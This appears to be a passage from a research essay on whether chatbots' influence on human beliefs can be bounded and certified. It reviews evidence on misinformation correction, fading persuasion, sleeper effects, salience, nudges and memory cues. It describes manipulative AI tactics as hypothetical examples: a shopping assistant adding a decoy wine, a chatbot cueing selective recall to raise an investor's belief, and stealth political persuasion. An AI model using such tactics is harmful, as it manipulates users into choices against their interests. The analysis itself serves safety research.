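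Outside the laboratory, a user gets far worse feedback. She may never find out whether a supplement helped her, and she cannot see the facts the chatbot left out. A developer can train a system on the results of millions of conversations, while each user learns only from her own. A new version of the system may also behave differently from the one she has learned to interpret.

Cai and Wang's game shows what happens when only one side adapts. The table gives the average points, calculated from their payoff formula, when the sender wants an answer 4 above the true number. A sender who exaggerates reports the true number plus 4, up to a maximum of 9.

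| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's points | Sender's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Believes him | 110 | 40 |
| Exaggerates by 4 | Believes him | 63 | 91 |
| Exaggerates by 4 | Subtracts 4 | 91 | 7 |
| Always says "9" | Subtracts 4 | 72 | 29 |

Real senders averaged only 37 points, so they fell far short of fully exploiting the most trusting receivers. A receiver who learns to subtract 4 does very well against a sender who keeps exaggerating by 4. Once the sender notices that she is subtracting, he can say "9" every time, and she earns no more than if she had ignored him. Ignoring him guarantees her 72 points whatever he does, but she gives up 38 points whenever he would have told the truth.

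## Whether changed beliefs last and can be corrected

An ideal Bayesian's belief changes only when new evidence arrives. Suppose a review raises the supplement reader's belief from 20% to 43%. If she learns nothing more, it should still be 43% a year later. If the website then admits that it chose which product to praise by tossing a coin, the review turns out to have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her belief should return to exactly 20%.

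People often go on using information after someone has withdrawn it, so a bad message can be harder to undo than a Bayesian model predicts. But most persuasion also wears off, so the harm may not last as long as the model predicts.

### The warehouse fire

Psychologists usually study retraction with a story about a warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert used in a well-known series of experiments in 1994. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describe the procedure:

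1. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements, one at a time, about an unfolding event.
2. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids.
3. A later statement withdraws it. One comparison group never sees this correction, and another never reads about the liquids at all.
4. Everyone answers questions. Some test memory, and others require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

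Correcting misinformation makes people rely on it less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never heard it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It occurs even in people who remember the correction, and even after a warning that misinformation tends to persist.

A guarantee has to be based on a comparison between people who read the correction and people who never heard the claim, because a correction can work much better than no correction and still leave its readers misled.

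*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* contrasts two explanations for the effect. People may recall the false claim but not its correction, or they may build a mental model of what happened, which is left with a gap when the correction removes the cause. Johnson and Seifert's results support the second explanation, because participants relied much less on the liquids to explain the fire when later statements pointed to arson instead.

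### How much influence remains

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrected claims still had a small influence (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would put the average corrected person at the 54th percentile of people who never heard the claim.

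The average combines corrections made under different conditions, and some of these matter for AI. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well if that source was credible, if people had met the claim repeatedly, or if time had passed before the correction. A chatbot that corrects itself has the advantage of being the original source, but all three disadvantages apply if the user trusts it and it has been repeating the claim for weeks.

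Experiments with made-up stories may also overstate how well corrections work. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy found that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than invented misinformation, and that corrections work less well in politics and marketing than in health. Appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking, which fits the result with arson. For scientific claims, a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that debunking fails on average. Butler and colleagues dispute this, and Chan and Albarracín answer them in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

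A retracted claim doesn't always keep affecting what people believe. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man named John, including a damaging one, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. The three experiments found mixed evidence that the retracted statement still affected their impression of John. A developer therefore can't measure how much of a claim's effect survives correction on one subject and assume the same for another.

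### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard tested false claims about the participants themselves, rather than about strangers as in the fire story. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. Afterwards they revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those given low scores did. This effect, known as belief perseverance, largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained it to participants and described how it might affect them.

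In 1980, Anderson, Lepper and Ross investigated why beliefs persist after the evidence for them is discredited. They gave people two case histories of firefighters, which suggested either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that cautious people do. Even after participants learned that the cases were invented, the two groups still held different opinions, and the difference was larger among people who had written an explanation of the supposed pattern.

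Explanations are a problem for guarantees because conversations naturally prompt people to give them. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an investor that a fund has beaten the market and asks her why that might be. She suggests that its managers are experienced and its fees are low. If the chatbot later withdraws its claim, she still has her own reasons for liking the fund, which the retraction doesn't address.

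### Whether it is rational to doubt a retraction

Defenders of the Bayesian model reply that a retraction is also just a message, and that people may reasonably doubt it. Suppose that after reading both the review and its retraction, the supplement reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the review was worthless and a 20% chance that it was sound. Her belief should then be

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 43% = 25%

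She has kept five points of the original rise without error. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* develops this argument formally and adds that it matters whether the two sources are independent. For instance, if the warehouse's owner denies that there were flammable liquids, he may be protecting himself from a negligence charge.

The reply explains several findings. An ideal Bayesian would give up a claim less readily if it came from a credible source, and would usually believe a source that admits its own mistake. The reply applies especially well to belief perseverance, because the experimenters who said the scores were fake had just admitted to lying. Evidence of arson should also make an ideal Bayesian less inclined to blame the liquids, because arson explains the fire without them.

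Bayesian models fit other findings less well. According to *Vaccination against misinformation*, people tend to believe misinformation more than its correction, whatever the source of the retraction. Bayes' rule also doesn't explain why a correction would work less well after a delay, unless the person takes the intervening silence as support for the claim. In the firefighter experiment, writing an explanation gave people no new grounds for distrusting the experimenters.

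*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) provides the most direct test. Many participants accepted the assumptions under which continued influence is rational, but very few could carry out the complex update that the Bayesian model requires. The model can therefore justify some continued influence, but it doesn't describe how most people arrive at their answers.

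Underinference alone can't explain the effect either. If someone changes her belief half as much as she should after reading a review, and half as much as she should after an equally strong message against it, she ends up with the belief she started with. A developer who adjusted Bayes' rule for underinference would therefore still predict that a full correction fully undoes the review's effect.

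The right remedy depends on the cause of the effect. If a user doubts the retraction, better evidence for it should help. If she believes it but has a gap in her understanding, she needs another explanation. In a proof, however, a limit on belief has to allow for the remaining influence whether or not it is rational.

### How quickly political advertising fades

The effect of a message often shrinks even if nobody corrects it. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that randomised the timing and volume of television advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry during his 2006 re-election campaign. The experiment involved about $2 million of television and radio advertising, and pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects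 of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports that the advertisements improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the week they aired. Their effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found that the effect of advertising in the 2000 presidential election halved in about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 elections for governor and Congress, the effect halved in one or two days, and no effect was detectable in the long run.

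Hill and colleagues explain this with two ways of forming an opinion. Some people adjust their opinion when each message arrives and store the result. They can forget the message and keep the opinion, much as a Bayesian can forget her evidence and keep her posterior. Others store no opinion and work one out from whatever they remember when someone asks, so a message affects their opinion only as long as they can recall it. Hill and colleagues think this second way is more common in politics, because few people think carefully about the messages they see.

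The effects of messages that people read attentively in surveys tend to last longer. Coppock (2017) found that, across 18 experiments, about half of the original effect remained after ten days. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles shifted readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month.

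Repeating a persuasive message can delay the fading of its effect. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people read either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were no more persuasive than one at first, but a week later 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks, the difference in durability was gone.

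### How long conversations with AI have an effect

The effects of a conversation might last longer than those of a television advertisement, because a conversation demands more thought. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. The data record, which Costello and colleagues corrected in September 2026, covers 2,044 people in the main analyses. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later, though only one of the two experiments, with 748 people after screening, included that follow-up.

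The correction followed a warning from the journal *Science*. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The main result still looks sound. Costello and colleagues reported that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

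Changes in political opinions have proved less durable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people. In the one with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, with new ratings from 2,782 people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

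In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated influence in ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 immediately after one openly persuasive conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, but 40% of the people assigned to the stealthy version never saw it mention the policy. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and measured their attitudes again three weeks later.

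| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% (from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No decline in the original analysis |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | British politics | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
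| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | British politics | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

Conspiracy beliefs may have remained weaker because the conversations gave people specific facts that they seldom heard disputed afterwards, whereas people who follow politics soon hear opposing arguments again. No experiment in the table tested this explanation.

The effects also seem to fade more slowly over time. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because the studies used different AI models and participants. The 14% is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. Even so, a developer who measured an effect for one month and assumed a constant rate of decay could seriously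 underestimate how much of it lasts.

### When a message gains force

When setting an upper limit on influence, it is usually cautious to ignore the fading of a message's effect, because a model without fading will overstate how much of the effect remains after a year. But people also forget warnings, and if a warning fades faster than the message it applies to, belief in the message can rise over time.

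A message's influence can grow over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and colleagues discovered it among American soldiers during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers first thought the soldiers had forgotten the film's doubtful source. But people in later experiments could still name the source, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between source and message weakens.

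Suppose an investor's confidence in a fund falls from 43% to 27% after she reads a notice about her adviser's commission. A month later she remembers the reasons for buying the fund but no longer connects them with the commission, and her confidence drifts back towards 43%. A test on the day she read the notice would have shown that it worked, but would have missed the later rise.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets on how opinions changed after people saw a message with a doubtful source or a disclaimer. On average, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and a later one. It rose by the same amount among people who had seen no message, so the message had not become more persuasive. But agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over time, so the gap between credible and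 doubtful sources narrowed.

Agreement did rise under narrower conditions. The increase was 0.25 standard deviations when the discrediting information came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message. The message also had to be strong enough to persuade by itself, and the warning strong enough to suppress its effect at first. Most participants were university students, and the typical group had only 27 people, so the exact figure may not carry over to chatbots. But a conversation about someone's savings could easily meet the conditions for the increase, especially if the disclosure comes at the end. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sleeper effect when the warning came first, which is a good reason to put it first.

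### The time horizon of a guarantee

A limit on belief change should include when it applies, because influence can shrink or grow after a conversation ends. For example, a rule might forbid any conversation from raising a user's confidence in a fund by more than 10 points. The table shows how two imaginary messages might affect the user.

| Message | End of the conversation | One month later | Ten months later |
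|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | +15 | +6 | +2 |
| Recommendation, then a notice about commission | +7 | +12 | +8 |

A check at the end of the conversation would reject the sales pitch and approve the recommendation, but a check after a month would reverse both results.

The horizon should depend on when the user can act. If she can buy the fund the same afternoon, the pitch wearing off by next month doesn't protect her. Hill and colleagues found that even short-lived effects of advertising affected votes when the advertisements ran just before an election. If she reviews her pension once a year, the effect after several months matters more.

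The safest rule would apply the limit at every moment from the first message onwards, but collecting the evidence for it would be slow. A developer who waited ten months for a follow-up might have replaced the chatbot by then. Evidence about the old version would support a guarantee for the new one only if the developer could show that both affect people in the same way.

The horizon also has to cover repeated conversations. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any effect survives to the next month. If the effects simply add up, the total just after each conversation approaches

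10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

Each conversation would stay within a 10-point limit, while the user's total change in belief would remain well above it. The climate experiment and the eight-week trial found no such build-up, but neither tested a long series of openly persuasive conversations.

### Promising to correct mistakes

A developer might accept that some messages will mislead people and promise to correct the false beliefs afterwards. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides encouraging evidence that such corrections can work. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, language models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the rise. But the participants had started out uncertain about the theory. Beliefs may be harder to correct in someone who has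 held them for a year and built other beliefs on them.

Corrections may also work best early. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have used chatbots to counter conspiracy theories that were still emerging. A developer who notices an error within hours could correct it early, but one who finds it in an audit six months later could not.

A correction has to last as long as the error it corrects. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) treats the effects of corrections as temporary and looks for ways to sustain them. Suppose a false message raises a user's confidence by 20 points and a correction then lowers it by 20. If half of the message's effect and a quarter of the correction's remain a month later, her confidence will be 5 points too high. A test done right after the correction would have shown a complete recovery.

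To support the promise, a developer would need an experiment with the same three groups as the warehouse-fire task: people who got the false message and the correction, people who got only the message, and people who got neither. The corrected group would have to match the group that got neither, at the delays and amounts of repetition the guarantee allows for. The developer would also have to show that corrections reach people, including those who have stopped using the chatbot.

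Even a perfect correction doesn't undo what someone has already done because of a false belief. If the investor has already moved her savings into the fund, learning the truth won't return the money. A guarantee that relied on correction would therefore have to limit what she can do before the correction arrives, for example by delaying large transfers for a few days.

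## Influence through attention and memory

A shopper can know the price and quality of two products and still have to decide how much price and quality matter. What she happens to be looking at can affect that decision, so her choice can change while her beliefs about the products stay the same. A system can also change what someone believes by reminding them of some of what they already know, without giving them any new evidence.

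### Two wines and a third

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, imagine someone choosing between a French syrah at $20 and an Australian shiraz at $10. He thinks the syrah is about 50% better, but it costs twice as much, so he buys the shiraz. A few weeks later he finds the same wines in a restaurant at $60 and $50. The syrah now costs only 20% more, and he orders it. The price difference is $10 both times, and his opinion of each wine hasn't changed.

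Their explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever stands out, or is salient. The model works in three steps:

1. For each product, compare its quality and its price with the averages for the products on offer. One measure of how much an attribute stands out is |value − average| / (value + average).
2. Whichever of the two has the higher figure is salient for that product.
3. Multiply the salient attribute by 2/(1 + δ) and the other by 2δ/(1 + δ), then subtract weighted price from weighted quality.

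The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no distortion, and close to 0 the shopper ignores everything except the salient attribute. If δ is 0.5, the salient attribute gets a weight of 4/3 and the other gets 2/3.

Suppose a shopper who has decided to buy a bottle of wine values a $10 shiraz at $20 and a $20 syrah at $28. The shiraz is the better buy because it leaves her $10 ahead, while the syrah leaves her only $8 ahead. When these are the only two wines on offer, price stands out more than quality for both, and she picks the shiraz. A shopping assistant trained to sell the syrah could add a third wine that she also values at $28 but that costs $30. The average price is now $20, the same as the syrah's, so the syrah's price no longer stands out and its quality does.

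| Wine | Value to her | Price | Real gain | Perceived gain, two wines | Perceived gain, three wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiraz | $20 | $10 | $10 | 0 | 0 |
| Syrah | $28 | $20 | $8 | −8 | 24 |
| Third wine | $28 | $30 | −$2 | Not offered | −21 |

The wine shopper switches to the syrah and is $2 worse off, although she is right about every price and every wine. Bordalo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made a similar switch. Most chose a good toaster at $20 over a somewhat better one at $30, but switched to the $30 one when a marginally better toaster at $50 was added. Economists have usually explained such switches by what buyers learn from the range on offer. That may be true of the toasters, but the wine shopper already knows what each bottle is worth to her.

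*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) applies the model to people who shop with AI assistance. When the better of two products costs no more, no shopper in the model prefers the worse one, whichever attribute is salient. Salience therefore matters only when the shopper faces a trade-off between quality and price, and δ limits how much she can lose. With a δ of 0.5, attention to quality can lead her to pay $10 more for a product worth just over $5 more to her, while attention to price can stop her from paying $10 more for one worth almost $20 more.

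### Experiments that hold goals or knowledge fixed

The most useful experiments rule out that people wanted different things or had learned something new. In *Does the visual salience of credit card features affect choice* (2022), participants had to pick the credit card with the lowest charges in a hypothetical scenario. The experimenters randomly made the interest rates, the fees, both or neither brighter than the other features. Even people who knew a lot about credit strongly favoured the card that was better on a bright feature. Differences in taste can't explain this result, since everyone had the same goal. But some people may never have read the dimmer figures, in which case they also had different beliefs about the cards.

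*Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) comes closer to separating attention from belief. Conlon set the value of each product attribute for participants, but they still reacted much more to some attributes than others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value and knew that the message was random. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from such a message, and a verifier that counts evidence would score it at zero.

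Mandel and Johnson, in *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, found that changing the background pictures and colours of a web page affected which products people chose. Knowing a product well doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Novices looked up different information, which could have changed their beliefs. Experts' choices also changed, but differences in what they looked up didn't explain the change. Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2012), in *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, found that people choosing food quickly were biased towards visually striking items.

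### How much defaults and order matter

A system can't entirely avoid influencing people through order and defaults, because any list has to put something first and any form has to specify what happens if the user does nothing. Researchers call it a nudge when someone deliberately steers people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving them free to choose.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined about 450 results from more than 200 studies and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Defaults, which apply unless a person chooses otherwise, had the largest effect of the nine techniques, at 0.62. The paper cites a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people as donors by default.

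Journals are more likely to publish successful results, so the true average is probably lower. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated the average at 0.04. Two later syntheses also found much smaller averages after correcting for publication bias. One, by Hu and colleagues, covers 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudges and is described in *Emotion Beyond Bias*. The other, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), covers incentives and training as well as nudges.

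| Analysis | Interventions | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Maier and colleagues | Help with following through, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Maier and colleagues | Structure, such as defaults and order | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Hu and colleagues | All nudges | 0.27 | About 0 |
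| Kaiser and colleagues | Behaviour change in general | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Structural nudges are the most relevant here, but the evidence on them is inconclusive, with a corrected estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections because they assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. That assumption implies many unpublished negative effects that may not exist. An analysis without it put the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

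A guarantee depends more on the spread of nudge effects than on their average. According to Replication Index, the true effects in Maier and colleagues' model have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve around 0.04, about one nudge in 16 has an effect above 0.5. A policymaker who picks a nudge in advance will probably be disappointed. Trials by two government units found effects of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. But a system that tries thousands of layouts on its users can keep the few that work. Some of these will push users in unexpected directions. Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire, reducing or even reversing the behaviour they are meant to encourage.

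These meta-analyses measure what people did, so they can't show how much of the effect came from changes in belief. A user might accept a default pension fund because she takes it as a recommendation, which would change her beliefs, or because switching is a nuisance. Disclosure might not help in either case. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't reduce its effect, though people are more susceptible when the nudge favours something they already wanted.

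### Reminders that favour one side

Memory cues can change beliefs directly. Suppose an investor thinks a fund has a 50% chance of being good, then reads one report about it from a source that is right 80% of the time. When she later decides whether to invest, she has a 50% chance of remembering the report, whatever it said. Now suppose a chatbot asks whether she recalls hearing anything good about the fund, which raises her chance of recalling a favourable report to 90% and lowers her chance of recalling an unfavourable one to 10%.

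This is a case of the model in Leung's *Memory Manipulation* (October 2026). The investor updates by Bayes' rule on whatever she recalls. The table compares an investor who knows how the question affects her memory with one who doesn't.

| What she recalls | Chance without the question | Chance with it | Belief if she knows its effect | Belief if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable report | 25% | 45% | 80% | 80% |
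| An unfavourable report | 25% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 26% | 50% |

The aware investor takes a blank memory as a bad sign, because a favourable report would probably have come to mind. Her average belief is therefore

0.45 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.5 × 26% = 50%

which equals her prior, as the martingale property requires. The unaware investor draws no conclusion from remembering nothing, so her average rises to 62%. The chatbot has moved her 12 points, on average, without telling her anything.

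If the aware investor buys whenever she is at least 80% sure, the question still raises her chance of buying from 25% to 45%.

Someone with many memories can be misled even more. If the fund is bad, only 20 of every 100 reports she has read are favourable. With the chatbot's cues, she recalls 18 of those and eight of the 80 unfavourable ones, so her favourable memories outnumber the unfavourable ones by more than two to one. Leung proves that as the number of reports grows, she becomes almost certain that the bad fund is good, even though she knows about the cues. She doesn't know how many reports she has forgotten, and her allowance for them stays limited while the favourable memories accumulate. People with few memories err in the other direction, which keeps the average belief across everyone at 50%.

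The proof assumes that very large memories are rare. In Leung's numerical examples without that assumption, cues made strongly favourable beliefs less common. Evidence from real persuasion is also thin. Leung cites a field experiment in which people aged 65 and over made up 5% of a retailer's customers but accounted for 40% of the effect of its advertising on purchases. They may have had more memories for the advertisements to revive, but they also differ from younger customers in many other ways. The evidence that memory affects how long persuasion lasts is better. In work by Graeber and colleagues, statistics initially changed beliefs more than stories did, but a day later people recalled the stories far more often and the stories had kept more of their effect.

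### Putting attention and recall into the model

Defenders of the Bayesian model can reply that it only needs to be extended to include memory and attention. Leung's investor already combines Bayesian updating with a model of recall. Attention could be added by weighing the effort of checking something against its benefit, as in resource-rational analysis, so that a shopper overlooks whatever takes too much effort to check. This answers the objection that Bayesian models can't represent these effects at all, but a proof would also need numerical values for the parameters these extensions add.

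*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes what a researcher would have to observe to measure attention. In its model, a consumer notices each attribute of a product with some probability, such as 0.6 for one and 0.9 for another. If she notices them independently, she considers both 54% of the time and neither 4%. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by offering her one product at a time with a single attribute in view, and can learn her preferences by having her compare pairs of products on one attribute at a time.

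That is feasible in a laboratory. Ordinary purchases are less informative, because a shopper who never notices battery life behaves like one who doesn't care about it. Conlon found that inattention can substantially bias estimates of people's preferences when those estimates are based on how choices respond to information. In a conversation, each message may also change what the user notices. A verifier would need a limit on how much any wording, colour or position can shift the user's attention, and the experiments on credit cards, web pages and food don't supply one. A modeller could explain the credit card result by assuming that bright figures take less effort to read, but would then have to measure that effort for every possible display.

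Recall is harder to measure. The verifier would need to know roughly how many relevant memories a user has, which side they support, how strongly each cue affects what she recalls, and whether she allows for that effect. Without this information, the verifier can't even predict the direction of the effect, since the same cue can lower the confidence of someone with few relevant memories and raise that of someone with many. A chatbot that stores years of a user's conversations may have better information about her memories than the verifier has.

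### What a limit on beliefs would miss

A guarantee that covers only beliefs about facts would miss influence through attention. The wine shopper has the same correct beliefs before and after she sees the third bottle, so her gap from the ideal Bayesian stays at zero. A developer could count "the syrah is the better buy" as a belief, and a check on that belief would detect the switch. But the verifier can't tell whether the new judgement is a mistake without knowing how much she values quality. The credit card experimenters avoided this problem by telling participants what to aim for, which a chatbot's developer can rarely do.

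Memory cues change beliefs, so a limit on each user's belief would cover them if the human model includes recall. A limit on the evidence in the chatbot's messages would not cover them, because the chatbot's question to the investor contains no evidence. A limit on the average shift in belief would also fail to cover them if users understand the cues, because users' average belief stays at 50% while more of them become sure enough to buy.

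## What can be certified with an imperfect model of people

A model of belief updating can be wrong about everyone and still support a proof, as long as the proof relies only on a limit on how people update their beliefs and everyone stays within that limit. The limit must be loose enough to hold for everyone, but if it is too loose, the guarantee won't be useful.

### A range instead of a prediction

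The reader in the earlier example gives a supplement a 20% chance of working and sees a review with a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, she should move to 43%. A developer who doesn't know her c (the weight she gives the evidence) or her d (the weight she gives her prior) might assume that c lies between 0.38 and 1, and d between 0.5 and 1. The 0.38 is Benjamin's average for experiments that paid people for accuracy, while the range for d is only illustrative. The table shows the four combinations of the extreme values.

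| c | d | Reader's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.38 | 1 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.38 | 0.5 | 43% |

Her belief rises with c and falls with d, so every combination within the ranges leaves her between about 28% and 60%. The developer can therefore prove that she will be at 60% or less after the review without knowing her exact c and d. That is enough if the specification allows up to 65%. If it allows only 50%, the verifier has to block the review, even though an ideal Bayesian would have stayed within that limit.

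The last row shows why one correct prediction is not enough to validate a model. The reader gives the evidence little more than a third of its proper weight and her prior half of its proper weight, and the two errors cancel. A developer who tested Bayes' rule on her with this review would predict her answer exactly. A second, equally strong review would reveal the mistake, because it would take her to 57% and an ideal Bayesian to 69%.

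The range also depends on where she starts.

| Belief before the review | Bayes' rule | Lowest final belief | Highest final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 41% |
| 20% | 43% | 28% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% | 75% | 92% |

Bayes' rule gives the upper limit for readers who start at 50% or above, but sceptical readers can end up well above the figure it gives. All the upper limits in the table require that c never exceeds 1. If the reader who starts at 20% had a c of 1.2 and a d of 0.5, she would reach 65%, and the proof would not cover her.

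### A margin around the correct belief

The ranges for c and d still assume that people follow Grether's rule. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) drops that assumption. The receiver may form his belief in any way, as long as it lies within a set distance of the correct Bayesian one. The sender doesn't know what error he will make, so she plans for the one that would be worst for her.

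In the simplest example, Alice knows a number drawn from a bell curve and wants Bob's estimate to equal a fixed multiple of it. For instance, she might be an adviser who knows how far a fund's return will be from its average and wants Bob to expect 60% of that difference. If Bob is an ideal Bayesian, she does best by telling him everything. If his estimate could be wrong by more than about 0.31 standard deviations, she would rather tell him nothing than everything. If it could be wrong by half a standard deviation, she does better still by telling him only about returns more than two standard deviations from the average.

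Massicot and Langbort's general results apply when both sides' payoffs are quadratic and the prior is the same in every direction. Under these conditions, they prove that Alice can come close to her best result with a simple linear policy. They also show that as Bob departs further from Bayes' rule, Alice shares less information, which harms him.

These theorems protect Alice, the sender, from mistakes made by Bob, the receiver, but a guarantee against manipulation has to protect Bob from Alice. A verifier could use the same definition of an almost-Bayesian receiver, but would have to assume that Bob makes whichever error helps Alice most.

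A single margin is also too loose for some readers. For the supplement review, a margin of 27 percentage points around the Bayesian answer covers every reader whose c and d are in the assumed ranges, whatever she believed beforehand. But it also allows for a reader who starts at 50% to become certain, although the assumed ranges keep her at or below 75%.

### Choices that are nearly the best

Other researchers allow a margin of error in what the receiver does instead of what she believes. In Chen and Lin's *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff, given the evidence, is within a small amount of the best available. This model includes receivers whose beliefs are slightly wrong. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and her probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points, the expected payoff of her choice is at most 0.1 below the best available.

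Suppose a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she gains 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one. If she is an ideal Bayesian, the prosecutor can get 60 convictions per 100 defendants. If she may accept a loss of up to 0.1, she might convict at a 45% probability of guilt, and he could then get 67 convictions. She might also refuse to convict unless the probability is above 55%, but he could still get almost 55 convictions.

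Chen and Lin prove that if each of the receiver's actions is the single best choice in some state of the world, the sender's best result is never much better or much worse than it would be with an ideal Bayesian receiver. The judge meets this condition because she should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

Some ordinary choices do not meet this condition. Suppose an adviser earns a commission on a fund that always returns slightly less than its rival. An ideal investor never buys it, but one who tolerates a small loss might buy it every time, so the adviser's success rate can jump from zero to 100%. The investor's loss is small by definition, so a guarantee about returns might still hold even though a guarantee about the investor's choice would fail.

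The upper limit can also fail when the receiver learns how to respond from repeated experience. Chen and Lin found an example in which a sender does much better against such a receiver than against an ideal Bayesian. This matters for chatbots because people often learn from experience how far to trust them.

The sender's best policy can be hard to calculate. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study a sender who expects the least favourable response the margin allows. They give efficient methods for problems with few states or few actions, but prove that no efficient exact method exists for the general problem unless P = NP. They also find problems in which plain recommendations earn the sender no more than half of what richer messages would.

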